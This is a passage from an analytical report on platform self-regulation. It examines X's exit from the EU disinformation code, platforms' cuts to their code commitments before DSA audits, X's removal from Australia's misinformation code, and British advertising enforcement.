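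So nobody can trace a penalty to leaving the code, though leaving may still have harmed X in less visible ways. Jourová said openly that Twitter had attracted attention by leaving, which would reduce E, the saving in enforcement, in the earlier inequality. But the sale of checkmarks and the restrictions on data would probably have attracted attention anyway, and nobody can observe how the Commission would have treated X if it had stayed.

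X and Musk have asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine, in the first challenge to a DSA enforcement action to reach that court. On 24 September 2026 the American government applied to intervene on their side. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) gives two main grounds. The first is that the Commission tried to extend its authority to American companies that neither operate nor have a presence in its jurisdiction. The second is that it looked beyond the corporate structure to Musk himself and his unrelated companies, basing the fine on the turnover of everything he ultimately controls. Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026) reports a Commission spokesperson's reply that the EU had a sovereign right to make such laws and was ready to defend its position in court.

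The case could affect how useful codes are to platforms, though it is not about codes. A platform gains from using a code to show compliance only if it would otherwise face a serious risk of a penalty. If the court narrows the Commission's reach, or the turnover on which it can base a fine, every very large platform will have somewhat less reason to sign a code or stay in one.

Some critics think the Commission should have focused on the law from the start. EU DisinfoLab (2026), a group that studies disinformation, argues that the code risked using up political capital and civil society resources that DSA enforcement badly needed. It also doubts that a voluntary code can credibly address problems rooted in platforms' business models. On this view, the public lost little when Twitter left, and the slow pace of the proceedings is a bigger worry.

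### The code that X kept

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube signed the hate speech code, a three-page document with 12 commitments, in May 2016. The main commitment was to review most reports of hate speech within 24 hours and remove the posts that qualified. The Commission added a regular monitoring exercise to give the companies a reason to keep this promise, according to *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* (2025).

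On 20 January 2025 the Commission and the Board recognised a revised version of the hate speech code under Article 45. The 12 signatories were Dailymotion, Facebook, Instagram, Jeuxvideo.com, LinkedIn, Microsoft's hosted consumer services, Snapchat, Rakuten Viber, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. Stieffatre noted in *European Commission officially integrates ‘Code of conduct on countering hate speech’* that they "still include X". X signed the revised code more than two years after Musk took over, so its participation was not just a commitment left over from before the takeover.

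Signatories committed to reviewing at least two-thirds of hate speech notices within 24 hours, according to Euronews (2025). The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) gives a lower target of "at least 50%" of the notices that monitoring organisations send. In one set of results, X falls between the two targets, meeting the lower one but missing the higher one.

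The first monitoring exercise ran from 3 November to 12 December 2025. As in mystery shopping, organisations with expertise in hate speech reported posts and recorded what the platforms did. Forty-one organisations from 24 EU countries sent 3,356 notices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published X's assessment under code of conduct* (2026). All 12 signatories agreed to take part, but only five received relevant notices.

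The Commission concluded that these five platforms had kept their commitment to review most notices within 24 hours. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, but not X, considered a significant share of the notices disputed or mistaken, often because the organisations had used the wrong reporting channel.

INACH, a network of anti-hate groups, coordinated the exercise. Its *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026) gives more detail, with figures from more than 2,000 cases.

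| Platform | Assessed within 24 hours | No sign of assessment | Removed after an ordinary user's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 82% | 0% | 39% |
| TikTok | 77% | 19% | 62% |
| Facebook | 72% | 5% | 60% |
| X | 55% | 41% | 53% |
| YouTube | 20% | 74% | 27% |

X met the 50% target on these figures but missed the two-thirds target. However, INACH judged whether a platform had assessed a notice by whether it responded. For every platform except Instagram, the share of notices with no sign of assessment is almost identical to the share that got no feedback. X may have reviewed some posts without responding to the notices. This may also explain why YouTube did so badly here but still satisfied the Commission.

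X's record under the hate speech code was thus middling. It was slower than TikTok and Meta's platforms, but it removed a larger share of reported posts than Instagram or YouTube. INACH found better results than in the previous year's exercise, but the Commission warns that the method has changed too much for comparison with earlier rounds. The figures therefore can't show whether X has become more or less diligent under Musk.

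### Why X left one code and stayed in the other

The hate speech code applies to content that is already illegal under national criminal law, such as public incitement to violence or hatred, whereas much disinformation is lawful. An owner who objects to restrictions on lawful speech could stay in the hate speech code and leave the disinformation code without contradicting himself.

X's behaviour since then largely fits this explanation. The groups in INACH's exercise associated X more than any other platform with geoblocking, hiding a post in one country while leaving it visible elsewhere. They reported this mostly in Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands. A company that wanted only to obey each country's law would do this.

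X has also accepted commitments on illegal content in the United Kingdom. In May 2026 it promised Ofcom, the regulator, that it would review reports of suspected illegal hate and terrorist content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s Ofcom accepts X commitments on illegal hate and terror content moderation*. Ofcom (2026) had gathered evidence that such content was persisting on some of the largest social media sites, and was particularly concerned after a series of attacks on British Jews. It was also backed by a statute, the Online Safety Act. The episode therefore shows that X will accept commitments on illegal speech under pressure, but not that it does so willingly.

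The difference in workload supports the same explanation. The hate speech code mainly requires a signatory to handle notices promptly and take part in a test lasting at most six weeks. The disinformation code, with its 43 commitments and six-monthly reports, requires much more work. A company that had just dismissed much of its staff would naturally drop the more demanding code first. X's August 2025 risk assessment under the DSA also lists the company's "economic capacity" among the factors it considered when it looked at further measures, alongside freedom of expression and other fundamental rights (X, 2025).

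But cost doesn't explain why Twitter left the disinformation code completely. It could probably have kept the cheap commitments and dropped the expensive ones, as other platforms did in 2025. That would have saved most of the money and avoided the row with Breton and Jourová. Either Twitter placed almost no value on being a member, or it saw some advantage in a clean break. (It is also possible that nobody was left in Brussels to negotiate anything subtler.)

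How much each code adds to the law explains most of the facts. The DSA already contains detailed rules on reporting and moderating illegal content, which Griffin thinks largely supersede the commitments in the original hate speech code. Leaving that code would have freed X from very little. Staying benefits X because adherence may count as an appropriate measure against risk, according to the European Commission's *The Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online +* (2025).

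The law on disinformation is much looser. X must still assess and reduce risks to elections and civic discourse, which its 2025 assessment covers, but the company can largely choose its own methods. Leaving the disinformation code freed it from specific promises that the DSA does not spell out, such as cooperating with fact-checkers. A company's hostility to a regulator may therefore be a poor guide to which codes it will leave.

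This explanation is hard to separate from the one about illegal speech, because the law already dictates most of what a platform must do about illegal content. A code that imposed expensive new duties on illegal content would help to distinguish them, and X's British commitments come closest to that. They seem to go beyond X's normal practice, since Ofcom, according to Digital Watch, expects X's British users to be among the best protected on the platform worldwide if the company meets its targets. This slightly favours the view that X objects mainly to restricting lawful speech, though Ofcom's powers may have mattered more than X's principles.

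Circumstances had also changed between the two decisions. Twitter left the disinformation code before the DSA applied to the company. By January 2025, when X signed the hate speech code, the Commission had been investigating it for more than a year, and signing was an easy way to look cooperative. That doesn't explain why X stayed out of the disinformation code, since rejoining would have looked cooperative too.

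## Platforms that stayed in the EU disinformation code but cut their commitments

Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok all stayed in the disinformation code after Twitter left. In January 2025, just before the code became part of the DSA and independent auditors began to check compliance, they gave up nearly a third of the measures they had accepted in 2022. Because the wording of the code barely changed, the episode is close to a natural experiment in how companies respond when a regulator gives a code more legal weight but still lets them choose their commitments.

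### How the code became auditable

The signatories themselves requested the code's conversion into a DSA code of conduct in October 2024, when they asked the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services to assess it under Article 45 (Hermanns, 2025, *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*). The two bodies endorsed the conversion separately on 13 February 2025, and it took effect on 1 July. The Commission and the Board also called on the signatories to develop their rapid response system for elections and crises, and to implement "structural indicators" to measure the code's overall impact.

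From July, the yearly audits that Article 37 of the DSA requires of very large platforms also covered the code commitments each platform had accepted. *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*, by Democracy Reporting International, a campaign and research group that has itself signed the code, says that after a negative finding a platform has one month to address the auditor's recommendations and must report back to the Commission. The platforms keep some influence over these audits, because each one gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and the Code of Conduct on Disinformation allows these benchmarks to differ between companies.

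Signatories could also revise their commitments before the audits began. The changes took effect as soon as signatories submitted them, and the Commission and the Board then assessed the revised code. The regulators therefore endorsed a code from which platforms had already cut commitments. They may have felt they had little choice. Digital Journal's *Facebook, TikTok harden EU commitment to tackle disinformation* quoted an EU official as saying of Meta that "we cannot force them to stay".

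### What the platforms dropped

In its *Analysis of CoP Commitments*, Democracy Reporting International (DRI) compared the subscription documents of 11 services belonging to the four companies. DRI counted 132 possible subscriptions per service, made up of the code's 128 measures and four commitments that it treated as measures. Total subscriptions across the 11 services fell 31%, from 855 in 2022 to 586 in 2025.

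| Chapter of the code | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 73 | 26 | −64% |
| Political advertising | 105 | 47 | −55% |
| Support for researchers | 82 | 39 | −52% |
| Placement of adverts | 73 | 45 | −38% |
| Tools for users | 110 | 74 | −33% |
| Monitoring of the code | 145 | 111 | −23% |
| Integrity of services | 47 | 42 | −11% |
| Transparency Centre | 154 | 139 | −10% |
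| Task-force | 66 | 63 | −5% |

Microsoft cut the most, roughly halving its commitments for each of Bing, LinkedIn and Microsoft Advertising. TikTok cut 37%, YouTube 25% and Facebook 14%. Meta's messaging services, WhatsApp and Messenger, started with few commitments and cut about 10% of them.

DRI's two publications differ on some details. LinkedIn's total for 2025 appears as 47, 48 or 51, depending on the table. The *Analysis* lists 23 monitoring measures for Google Advertising in 2022, although the monitoring chapter has only 13. The other brief gives the service a total of 69 rather than 79. These discrepancies don't change the overall fall of 31%.

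That figure probably understates the loss, because it gives every measure the same weight. The code's last three chapters, on the Transparency Centre, the Task-force and monitoring, cover administrative work such as maintaining a website, attending meetings and filing reports. The platforms kept most of these commitments. Subscriptions to measures in the other chapters fell by 44%, from 490 to 273. By 2025 the three administrative chapters made up more than half of the platforms' remaining subscriptions.

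TikTok and Google Advertising each dropped all 24 of their measures on political adverts, saying they did not allow such adverts. These account for 48 of the 58 subscriptions lost in the chapter on political advertising. Without that chapter, the overall fall is 28%, and TikTok's is 20% rather than 37%.

DRI doesn't accept the bans as a full excuse. A platform that bans political adverts still has to define and find them, and two of the abandoned commitments were about agreeing on a definition and applying it consistently. DRI had found political actors getting around TikTok's ban during elections in Romania. The ban also doesn't explain the timing of TikTok's decision well. The company had been publishing figures on how it enforced the ban, so it had presumably accepted at least some of these measures while the ban was in force.

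### The reasons the platforms gave

Google said that fact-checking was not a "relevant, pertinent and practicable" way to reduce disinformation risks on YouTube and Search. This is almost exactly the code's wording for when a signatory may unsubscribe. Google also said it offered users other ways to judge whether information was accurate, but didn't list them.

A platform's explanation that it dropped a measure because the measure was irrelevant is weak evidence of its motive. Under the code's preamble, signing up to all *relevant and pertinent* measures counts as a possible way to reduce risk under the DSA. A platform that called a measure relevant but too expensive would weaken its claim to have done this, so it has good reason to call the measure irrelevant whatever its real motive.

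LinkedIn said that fact-checking was out of proportion to its risk profile. But in its August 2024 risk assessment, it had rated election misinformation as "likely" and "critical", with a "high" overall risk, and had listed work with external fact-checkers among its safeguards. LinkedIn was more candid about its commitments on media literacy and safe design, citing "auditing challenges" and complaining that the terms were too vague.

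In its subscription document, TikTok (2025) gave reasons measure by measure, and some are convincing. One measure concerns companies that buy advertising on behalf of others, which TikTok doesn't do, although it had accepted the measure in 2022 along with every other one in that chapter. TikTok dropped another measure, on safe design, because the DSA already covered the subject and auditors already checked it. But for a measure on keeping adverts away from disinformation, TikTok named no obstacle. It said only that it remained committed to the goal and aimed to subscribe "when practicable to do so".

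All four companies abandoned Commitment 27, which was to develop and fund an independent body to vet researchers who wanted access to data. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers, had already started work on such a body. The law partly filled the gap. In July 2025 the Commission adopted rules on giving vetted researchers access to platforms' non-public data, according to *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article in the accounting firm KPMG's journal Compact.

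Cost and legal risk probably explain the cuts more than hostility to Brussels does. Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments under European Code of Practice* found it paradoxical that the same companies had just accepted the hate speech code's integration into the DSA. It is less paradoxical if platforms judge a code by how much it adds to their legal obligations, as X seems to.

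### TikTok's condition and Meta's caveat

After the cuts, only Facebook, Instagram and TikTok still had any fact-checking commitments, and Meta and TikTok both qualified theirs. Meta wrote that it would keep the fact-checking chapter under review in light of its announcements of 7 January 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg said it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. Meta was replacing it with Community Notes, in which users write and rate corrections. TikTok kept some of its commitments "on the condition that other signatories providing similar services do likewise".

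Besides limiting free riding, a condition like TikTok's can help keep companies in a code, because each knows that its own departure may cause others to leave. But that works only if everyone can tell when the condition has failed, and TikTok did not say which services were "similar" or how long it would wait. If YouTube, an obvious candidate, counts as similar, the condition had already failed when the Commission published it, because YouTube had dropped all 11 of its fact-checking measures in the same round of revisions.

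TikTok stayed in the code. Its *Report March 2026* (2026), which covers the second half of 2025, lists 13 fact-checking partners working in 23 languages of the European Economic Area (EEA). They reviewed 13,267 videos from the EEA, and TikTok removed 1,600 as a result. Those were only 0.7% of the videos it removed for misinformation, although TikTok also uses its partners' findings to guide its moderators.

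TikTok may have been thinking mainly of Meta. DRI expected TikTok to follow if Meta withdrew, but Meta has not withdrawn. Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026), updated in June, still follows the subscription form of January 2025 and repeats the warning that Meta is reviewing its practices. By September 2026, however, Meta was testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries, according to EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026), which also cites a finding that notes reached just 3% of flagged posts on Instagram. If Meta made the same change in Europe, TikTok would have an excuse to leave as well, and the fact-checking chapter could lose its last large platforms.

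Perhaps TikTok never needed the condition, because leaving would have saved it little. It pays fact-checkers standard rates for their work, and its moderators rely on them to enforce its own rules, so it would probably have kept using them without the commitment. Dropping them in 2025 would also have been awkward because TikTok was negotiating with the Commission over its advertising archive that year.

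The same report shows that TikTok kept doing some things it no longer promised to do. It had dropped Measure 31.1, on using fact-checkers' work consistently across its service, but continued to publish the figures that the measure requires. It also still reported on how it enforced its ban on political adverts. TikTok now chooses whether to continue these practices, and no auditor will check them as code commitments.

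A casual reader of the report could easily miss the change. The web page still lists all six measures under Commitment 1 as ones TikTok "signed up" to, and only the entries further down show that it has not subscribed to five of them.

### Were the platforms keeping their promises before?

On the day the Commission published the new commitments, the European Fact-Checking Standards Network called the platforms' record since 2022 "shaky at best" (EFCSN, 2025). The network's members have a financial interest, since many rely heavily on money from platforms, but other evaluators have also found large gaps.

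The most detailed evidence comes from *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Botan and Meyer, 2025), an evaluation for EDMO that covers January to June 2024, before the platforms revised their commitments. Two reviewers independently assessed each of seven services on eight commitments, using a common grid and checking the platforms' claims against outside sources where they could. EDMO also surveyed 91 experts from 25 countries about how useful the platforms' efforts had been.

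Microsoft scored "low" on all eight commitments, though Botan and Meyer say the result should be read alongside the particular risks of its services. Meta scored "partial" on six and "low" on two. Google and TikTok did somewhat better, but none of the four offered full transparency or solid evidence of impact.

| Company | Cooperation with fact-checkers | Use of fact-checks | Vetting researchers' access to data | Decision on fact-checking in January 2025 |
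|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | High | High | Low | Dropped everything |
| Microsoft | Low | Low | Low | Dropped everything |
| Meta | Partial | Partial | Low | Kept most, under review |
| TikTok | Partial | Partial | Partial | Kept most, some on condition |

Poor compliance alone doesn't explain which platforms dropped their fact-checking commitments. Google dropped its commitments despite having the best grades of the four. EDMO's reviewers credited it with testing how well its information panels worked and with funding fact-checkers, and the experts in the survey rated its support for fact-checking as "good". TikTok kept its commitments, although the same experts rated its support as "very poor".

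The grades measure how complete and verifiable the companies' reports were, which is only a rough guide to what the companies did. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, so some experts answered after the cuts became public and may have marked the companies down for them, which if anything makes Google's good rating more striking.

The clearing-out explanation fits Microsoft much better. It also fits Commitment 27, which all four companies dropped and on which none had scored better than "partial". When the platforms withdrew such promises, the public probably lost little except the chance to hold the platforms to them later.

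### Did the audits drive commitments out?

The timing strongly suggests that the audits influenced the platforms' decisions to cut commitments. The platforms had been signed up to the same text since 2022, and the main upcoming change was who would check compliance. EFCSN found it incongruous that companies should reject measures they had accepted when the code was weaker, but a company worried about legal risk has the most reason to reject them when the code becomes stronger.

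DRI calls the argument from legal risk weak, noting that the code's measures are often more specific than the DSA and so should be easier to audit. This is a fair answer to LinkedIn's complaint about vague terms, but specific promises are also easier to break. Commitment 31, for example, calls for platforms to use fact-checkers' work with "full coverage of all Member States and languages". A company with a good programme in 20 countries would still fall short of this commitment, though it could present the same programme as a success under the DSA's looser duty to reduce risk.

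The results of earlier DSA audits give companies another reason to cut their commitments. Of the 21 platforms whose 2024–25 audits had appeared when Compact reviewed them, 19 received a negative overall opinion, even though auditors gave negative opinions on only 6% of individual obligations. A few failures are apparently enough for a negative overall opinion, so each extra commitment adds another chance of getting one, and a platform gets no obvious credit in the audit for volunteering for more.

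Microsoft dropped promises it was keeping poorly because auditors were about to check them, so poor compliance and fear of audits are largely the same explanation in its case. Google's record was relatively good, so fear of audits explains its cuts better than poor compliance does, but the evidence isn't conclusive. The platforms revised their commitments in the same weeks that a new US administration hostile to EU content rules took office, and the dates alone can't separate the effect of the audits from that of US politics. Meta, which had aligned itself most publicly with that administration, made some of the smallest cuts, which counts somewhat against politics as the main cause.

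It is still uncertain whether audits will improve the surviving commitments. Google's second audit year ended on 31 May 2025, a month before the conversion, so that audit did not cover the disinformation code. Compact places the first audits of the code in the 2025–26 cycle. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) write that platforms were still publishing reports from that cycle on 1 December 2026. They found that child safety dominated this year's reports, but caution that the reports don't establish whether companies are keeping users safe.

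Auditors began covering the hate speech code a year earlier than the disinformation code, and coverage was uneven at first. Five of the seven very large platforms that had signed the hate speech code included results in their 2025 audit reports. TikTok's report did not yet cover the code, and X did not report on individual commitments.

Independent measurements suggest that the code still has plenty to do. For Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026), professional fact-checkers assessed samples of the posts people were most likely to see on six large platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain during October 2025. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* reports that 81% of eligible low-credibility channels on YouTube appeared to earn money from adverts, compared with 90% of high-credibility ones. On Facebook the figures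 were 22% and 51%. Science Feedback is a signatory of the code and a paid partner of TikTok, and it had to infer these figures from public signals because the platforms disclose so little. Even so, the gap on YouTube is very small for a company that has signed a code meant to cut off funding for disinformation.

DRI notes that signatories' reports under the code have been the only source of figures on how many researchers ask platforms for public data under the DSA and how many the platforms turn away. TikTok's March 2026 report, for instance, records 131 accepted applications for its research tools and 57 rejections.

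Signatories can still unsubscribe from measures after the conversion, so a platform that fails an audit can either fix the problem or drop the commitment before the next audit. Dropping it will often be cheaper. DRI argues that a platform that drops a commitment must show that its alternative works at least as well, but that will deter companies only if the Commission asks for the evidence.

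## The removal of X from Australia's misinformation code

An independent committee removed X from Australia's misinformation code in November 2023, six months after X withdrew from the EU's. A year later, the government's attempt to back the code with legal powers failed, so the Australian case is a rough test of whether companies stay in codes because they fear a law.

### A code with two compulsory commitments

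The Digital Industry Group Inc (DIGI), a trade association, launched the Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation on 22 February 2021, after pressure from the government. DIGI represented Facebook, Google, Microsoft, TikTok, Twitter and the online marketplace Redbubble, according to The Star's *Global tech firms in Australia launch anti-disinformation code* (2021). The companies had until May to choose their commitments, and the media regulator, ACMA (2021), urged them to accept all of the code's objectives.

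DIGI's *Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation* (2021) sets minimum commitments for all signatories and makes the rest optional, on the grounds that the industry is so diverse. The current version has 11 "outcomes", two of which are mandatory, according to ACMA's *Digital platforms' efforts under voluntary arrangements to combat misinformation and disinformation* (2024). Every signatory must take measures to reduce the risk of harm from false content and tell the public about them. The optional outcomes include giving users a way to report content, cutting off advertising money for disinformation and supporting independent researchers. Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok have accepted all 11 outcomes, while Adobe has accepted five.

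Signatories also decide how to achieve each outcome. Those with more than a million monthly users in Australia must report every year, while smaller ones only have to update their first report when something material changes. But the code doesn't require companies to disclose their user numbers, so ACMA can't easily tell which ones must report every year.

ACMA oversees the code and reports to the government on how well it works, but cannot enforce it. A sub-committee whose members are independent of both DIGI and the signatories handles complaints, according to UTS (2023). The sub-committee's strongest sanction is to remove a signatory. Under the conditions quoted by the blog North Coast Voices, which reproduced the decision on X, the breach must be serious, and the signatory must have refused to fix it or to cooperate, unless the breach cannot be corrected.

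### The complaint against X

In October 2023 Australians voted on whether to create an Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Voice to Parliament. X had a policy against some kinds of misleading content during referendum campaigns. On 26 September the campaign group Reset Tech Australia noticed that users could apparently no longer report breaches of this policy, and it tried to contact X the next day. The group then complained to DIGI, and the sub-committee learned of the complaint on 6 October, about a week before the vote.

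Information Age reported that X agreed to attend a hearing but pulled out with less than two hours' notice, citing ill health. X also didn't answer the sub-committee's questions. On 27 November the sub-committee gave DIGI its finding and called X's refusal to engage "disappointing and irresponsible", according to B&T's *Disinformation Regulation Called For After X Kicked Out Of Social Self-Reg Code*.

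The case was easy to decide. The finding covered only the missing reporting channel, as iTnews noted, so the sub-committee didn't have to judge whether any post was false. Its terms of reference also gave the example of a signatory that, for an extended period and without reasonable excuse, fails to let the public report breaches of its policies.

The reporting channel was also one of the code's optional outcomes, so X was removed for breaking a commitment it had chosen to make. If X had dropped that commitment beforehand, as platforms in the EU code later dropped theirs, Reset Tech Australia's complaint would have been much weaker.

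A second complaint from the same group alleged that Meta's system of warning labels was less robust than its transparency report claimed. The sub-committee found no convincing evidence of false statements and dismissed the complaint. Under its rules, a transparency report breaches the code only if it is "materially false", according to InnovationAus. Meta later clarified how its report described fact-checking. Reset Tech Australia's *Statement on our complaint against Meta* pointed out that DIGI depends on contributions from social media companies. That is a fair concern about DIGI, which administers the code, but it applies less to the sub-committee, whose members are outsiders.

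When ACMA wrote its 2024 report, these were the only two complaints that the sub-committee had considered. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that the procedure works better against a company that stops responding than against one that complies only on paper. A complainant would struggle to prove that a company was complying only on paper, because signatories had set themselves no performance targets and Moonshot, a firm that ACMA hired to examine how to measure compliance, concluded that checking the platforms' data independently was essentially infeasible.

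### What X lost in practice

X lost no legal protection when it was removed from the code, because signing had not given it any. It got some bad publicity, but it also no longer had to report on its work against misinformation, as Brookes pointed out in *Musk shtick*. According to UTS (2024), no rules on misinformation or disinformation applied to X in Australia after that.

X's penalty for breaking the code was removal, which freed it from the code's obligations. ACMA called removal a "blunt instrument" because the public also loses the company's transparency reports. That loss affects users and researchers more than the company. X could have resigned from the Australian code, as it had from the EU's, but seems not to have bothered.

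As far as ACMA knew, X never formally responded to the decision, and it didn't answer ACMA's questions about it. In April 2024, after a man killed six people at a shopping centre in Bondi Junction, false claims about his identity spread online. ACMA asked platforms what they had done about misinformation after this attack and another at a Sydney church. X met the regulator but hadn't supplied the information by September. Four other companies outside the code (Discord, Reddit, Snap and Yahoo) did reply, so being outside the code doesn't explain X's failure to supply the information.

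### The failed bill as a test of the threat model

ACMA had been asking for legal powers since June 2021, and the government published a draft bill in June 2023. The version that reached Parliament in 2024 would have let ACMA demand information and impose its own standard if the code kept falling short, with large civil penalties, according to InnovationAus' *Watchdog lashes platforms’ ‘patchy’ misinformation data again*. ACMA also expected to be able to make major platforms outside the code keep and hand over records. The bill failed at the end of 2024.

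If companies sign codes to head off legislation, they can be expected to join and behave well while a bill is pending, then leave or ask for easier terms once it fails.

The first half of that prediction did badly. X ignored the sub-committee only five months after the draft bill appeared. Its conduct gave supporters of the bill a useful example: Reset Tech Australia responded to the removal by calling urgently for legislation, and ACMA used the case to argue for new powers. A company as prominent as X could expect to influence the chance of a law, so either it didn't take the threat seriously or it didn't mind. (The bill failed anyway, so defying the code cost X little.)

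The threat of legislation did not bring in many new members either. During 2023 ACMA wrote to Discord, Pinterest, Reddit, Snap, Spotify, Telegram, Tumblr, Twitch, WeChat and Yahoo, encouraging them to sign. Only Twitch did, in February 2024. Legitimate, which makes an AI tool for journalists, joined in May. The others had little reason to follow, since one more signature was unlikely to stop the bill, and the bill's powers would have applied to non-signatories too.

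The pending bill also delayed improvements to the code. Signatories are supposed to review the code every two years, but in 2024 they postponed the review because they didn't know what would happen to the bill. ACMA thought this was reasonable, although it had been complaining for years about poor data and the lack of performance targets, and the review was the obvious time to address both.

After the bill failed, the large companies stayed in the code, and Legitimate was the only one of the nine 2024 signatories no longer listed. ACMA's summary of its 2025 report, *Digital platforms’ efforts under voluntary arrangements to combat disinformation and misinformation* (2026), shows that each of the remaining eight committed to as many outcomes as before. In the same period, Google, Microsoft and TikTok made deep cuts to their commitments under the EU code, which was gaining legal force. Companies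 seem to find it easier to stay in a voluntary code with weak enforcement than in one with auditors.

But the number of outcomes is a crude measure. ACMA (2025) found that support for independent fact-checking appeared to be stalling. Brookes reports in *Big tech’s platform fact checking ‘stalling’ in Australia* that Meta and Google had abandoned efforts to verify information with experts. The number of Facebook and Instagram posts carrying fact-checkers' warning labels in Australia fell by about 3 million in 2024. Facebook alone had more than 9.2 million the year before. TikTok removed 20,954 videos for misinformation, down from 28,511.

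The bill's failure is unlikely to explain these declines, because the figures cover 2024 and the bill didn't fail until late that year. The platforms may not have reduced their efforts, since some attributed the declines to better moderation and the amount of misinformation varies from year to year.

The postponed review of the code is better evidence for the threat model. The previous review, in 2022, had strengthened the code by adding commitments and improving the definition of harm, according to DIGI (2025). The postponed review opened on 30 September 2025, and UTS (2025) reported that its main question was whether to remove misinformation from the code. The code would then have covered only disinformation, meaning falsehoods spread deliberately. ACMA had wanted both included from the start. In its response, UTS argued that sharing responsibility with others should not lead platforms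 to scale back their own contributions.

The industry was thus considering easier terms less than a year after the threat of a law had receded, much as the model predicts. But in June 2026 DIGI said that the rules updated through the review would also require platforms to explain their algorithms better, label AI-generated content and formally support election integrity, according to MLex's *Big Tech platforms block 'millions of fake accounts' in Australia* (2026). It is unclear whether misinformation remained fully within the code's scope. Adobe was not among the seven companies MLex named, but that list may have been incomplete, and ACMA's *Online disinformation and misinformation* still lists Adobe as a signatory.

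The small burden of staying in the code explains the companies' behaviour better than the threat of a law does. The code has no audits or fines, its outcomes are broad, and, according to its original text, the signatories already had a range of measures in place. A company that left would avoid little beyond the work of writing a yearly report, and would attract criticism. The threat may never have disappeared, though, because the government could have introduced another bill.

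### Codes that a company cannot leave

Australia also has legally enforceable industry codes. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, industry associations draft codes on illegal and harmful material for different parts of the online industry, such as social media or search engines. The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, registers a code if it offers adequate protection, and can write a binding standard instead if it doesn't. A registered code applies to every company in that part of the industry, including those that didn't help write it. The regulator can order a company to comply and seek penalties in court if the company refuses.

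A company can't leave such a code without leaving the business, and it can't drop individual commitments either. It can still disobey the code, challenge the regulator in court or try to influence the drafting.

X's dispute with eSafety shows the difference that legal powers make, although it concerned a demand for information rather than a registered code. eSafety fined X more than A$600,000 for failing to provide the information. When X didn't pay, eSafety asked the Federal Court for a civil penalty, and X responded by seeking judicial review, as UTS described in April 2024. X had been uncooperative with both eSafety and DIGI, but DIGI's sub-committee could only remove it from the code, whereas eSafety could pursue it without its consent, which X thought worth contesting in court.

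Binding codes also make the drafting stage more important to companies. DIGI routinely contributes to online safety codes, including recent ones on search engines and age checks for adult content, according to Information Age's *X suspended by Australian tech lobby over unpaid fees*. The headline suggests that X still had some kind of DIGI membership after losing its place in the misinformation code, although DIGI had removed Twitter from its public list of members in late 2023. X may have cared more about influencing binding codes than about signing voluntary ones, but its unpaid fees suggest that even this influence wasn't a high priority.

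The government is now moving away from these binding codes as well. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026) reports that a review of the Online Safety Act concluded the framework had not kept pace with changes online. In November 2026 Parliament passed a law that requires internet companies to act proactively against harmful content and features, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue, according to Reuters' *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026). The law covers AI chatbots as well as social media, games and apps, according to Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*.

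The News International's *Australia tightens rules on internet platforms with new harmful content law* (2026) describes this general duty as a replacement for the existing online codes. DIGI's misinformation code was never registered under the Online Safety Act, so it presumably remains voluntary, and X can stay outside it.

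## Advertising self-regulation in the United Kingdom and the United States

British advertisers can't resign from the code that governs their adverts, because they never sign it. Australia's registered online codes also bind companies that never agreed to them, but those codes are backed by statute. In Britain, the companies that sell advertising space do much of the enforcing, because they can refuse to carry an advert. The American system is closer to an ordinary voluntary scheme, since a company can decline to take part, though it is then usually referred to a regulator. The British and American systems have both lasted more than 50 years.

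### How the British code reaches companies that never signed it

The British advertising industry created the Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP) in 1961 to write its code, and the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) to enforce it, according to ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2025*. CAP's members are trade associations for advertisers, agencies and media owners, and advertisers don't have to join one. CAP's *Non-broadcast compliance procedures* says that the associations agree to secure compliance through their own members, and that media owners refer to the code in the terms on which they accept adverts. A company that buys a poster site therefore accepts the code even if it belongs to none of the associations.

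Codes that apply only to signatories cover less of the market. Brands and talent agencies can choose whether to sign Britain's Influencer Marketing Code of Conduct. According to the Online Advertising Taskforce's *Progress Report 2025*, the code covered about 35% of its market in May 2025, and its promoters believe it covered 50% by the end of the year.

Most advertisers follow the ASA's rulings, partly because ignoring them looks bad. For those that don't, the ASA has a range of sanctions. Outside broadcasting they run roughly as follows, although the ASA chooses among the middle steps to suit the case:

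1. The ASA rules against an advert and asks the advertiser to promise in writing to change or withdraw it.
2. If the advertiser doesn't, CAP's compliance team sets a deadline. After a ruling this is normally 24 hours. In cases without a ruling it is usually up to five working days, or about four weeks when CAP has warned a whole sector.
3. The ASA names the advertiser on its website and tries to get the entry into search results for the company's name. It can also buy search adverts that publicise the breach. Influencers who keep failing to label their adverts go on a separate list for up to three months.
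4. The ASA asks search engines and social media companies to remove the material. CAP can also advise media owners to stop selling the advertiser space.
5. Trade bodies withdraw privileges. Royal Mail can cancel its bulk discount, which can make a direct mail campaign prohibitively expensive, and poster companies can insist on vetting an advertiser's posters for up to two years.
6. The ASA refers the advertiser to Trading Standards, the local authority service that enforces consumer law.

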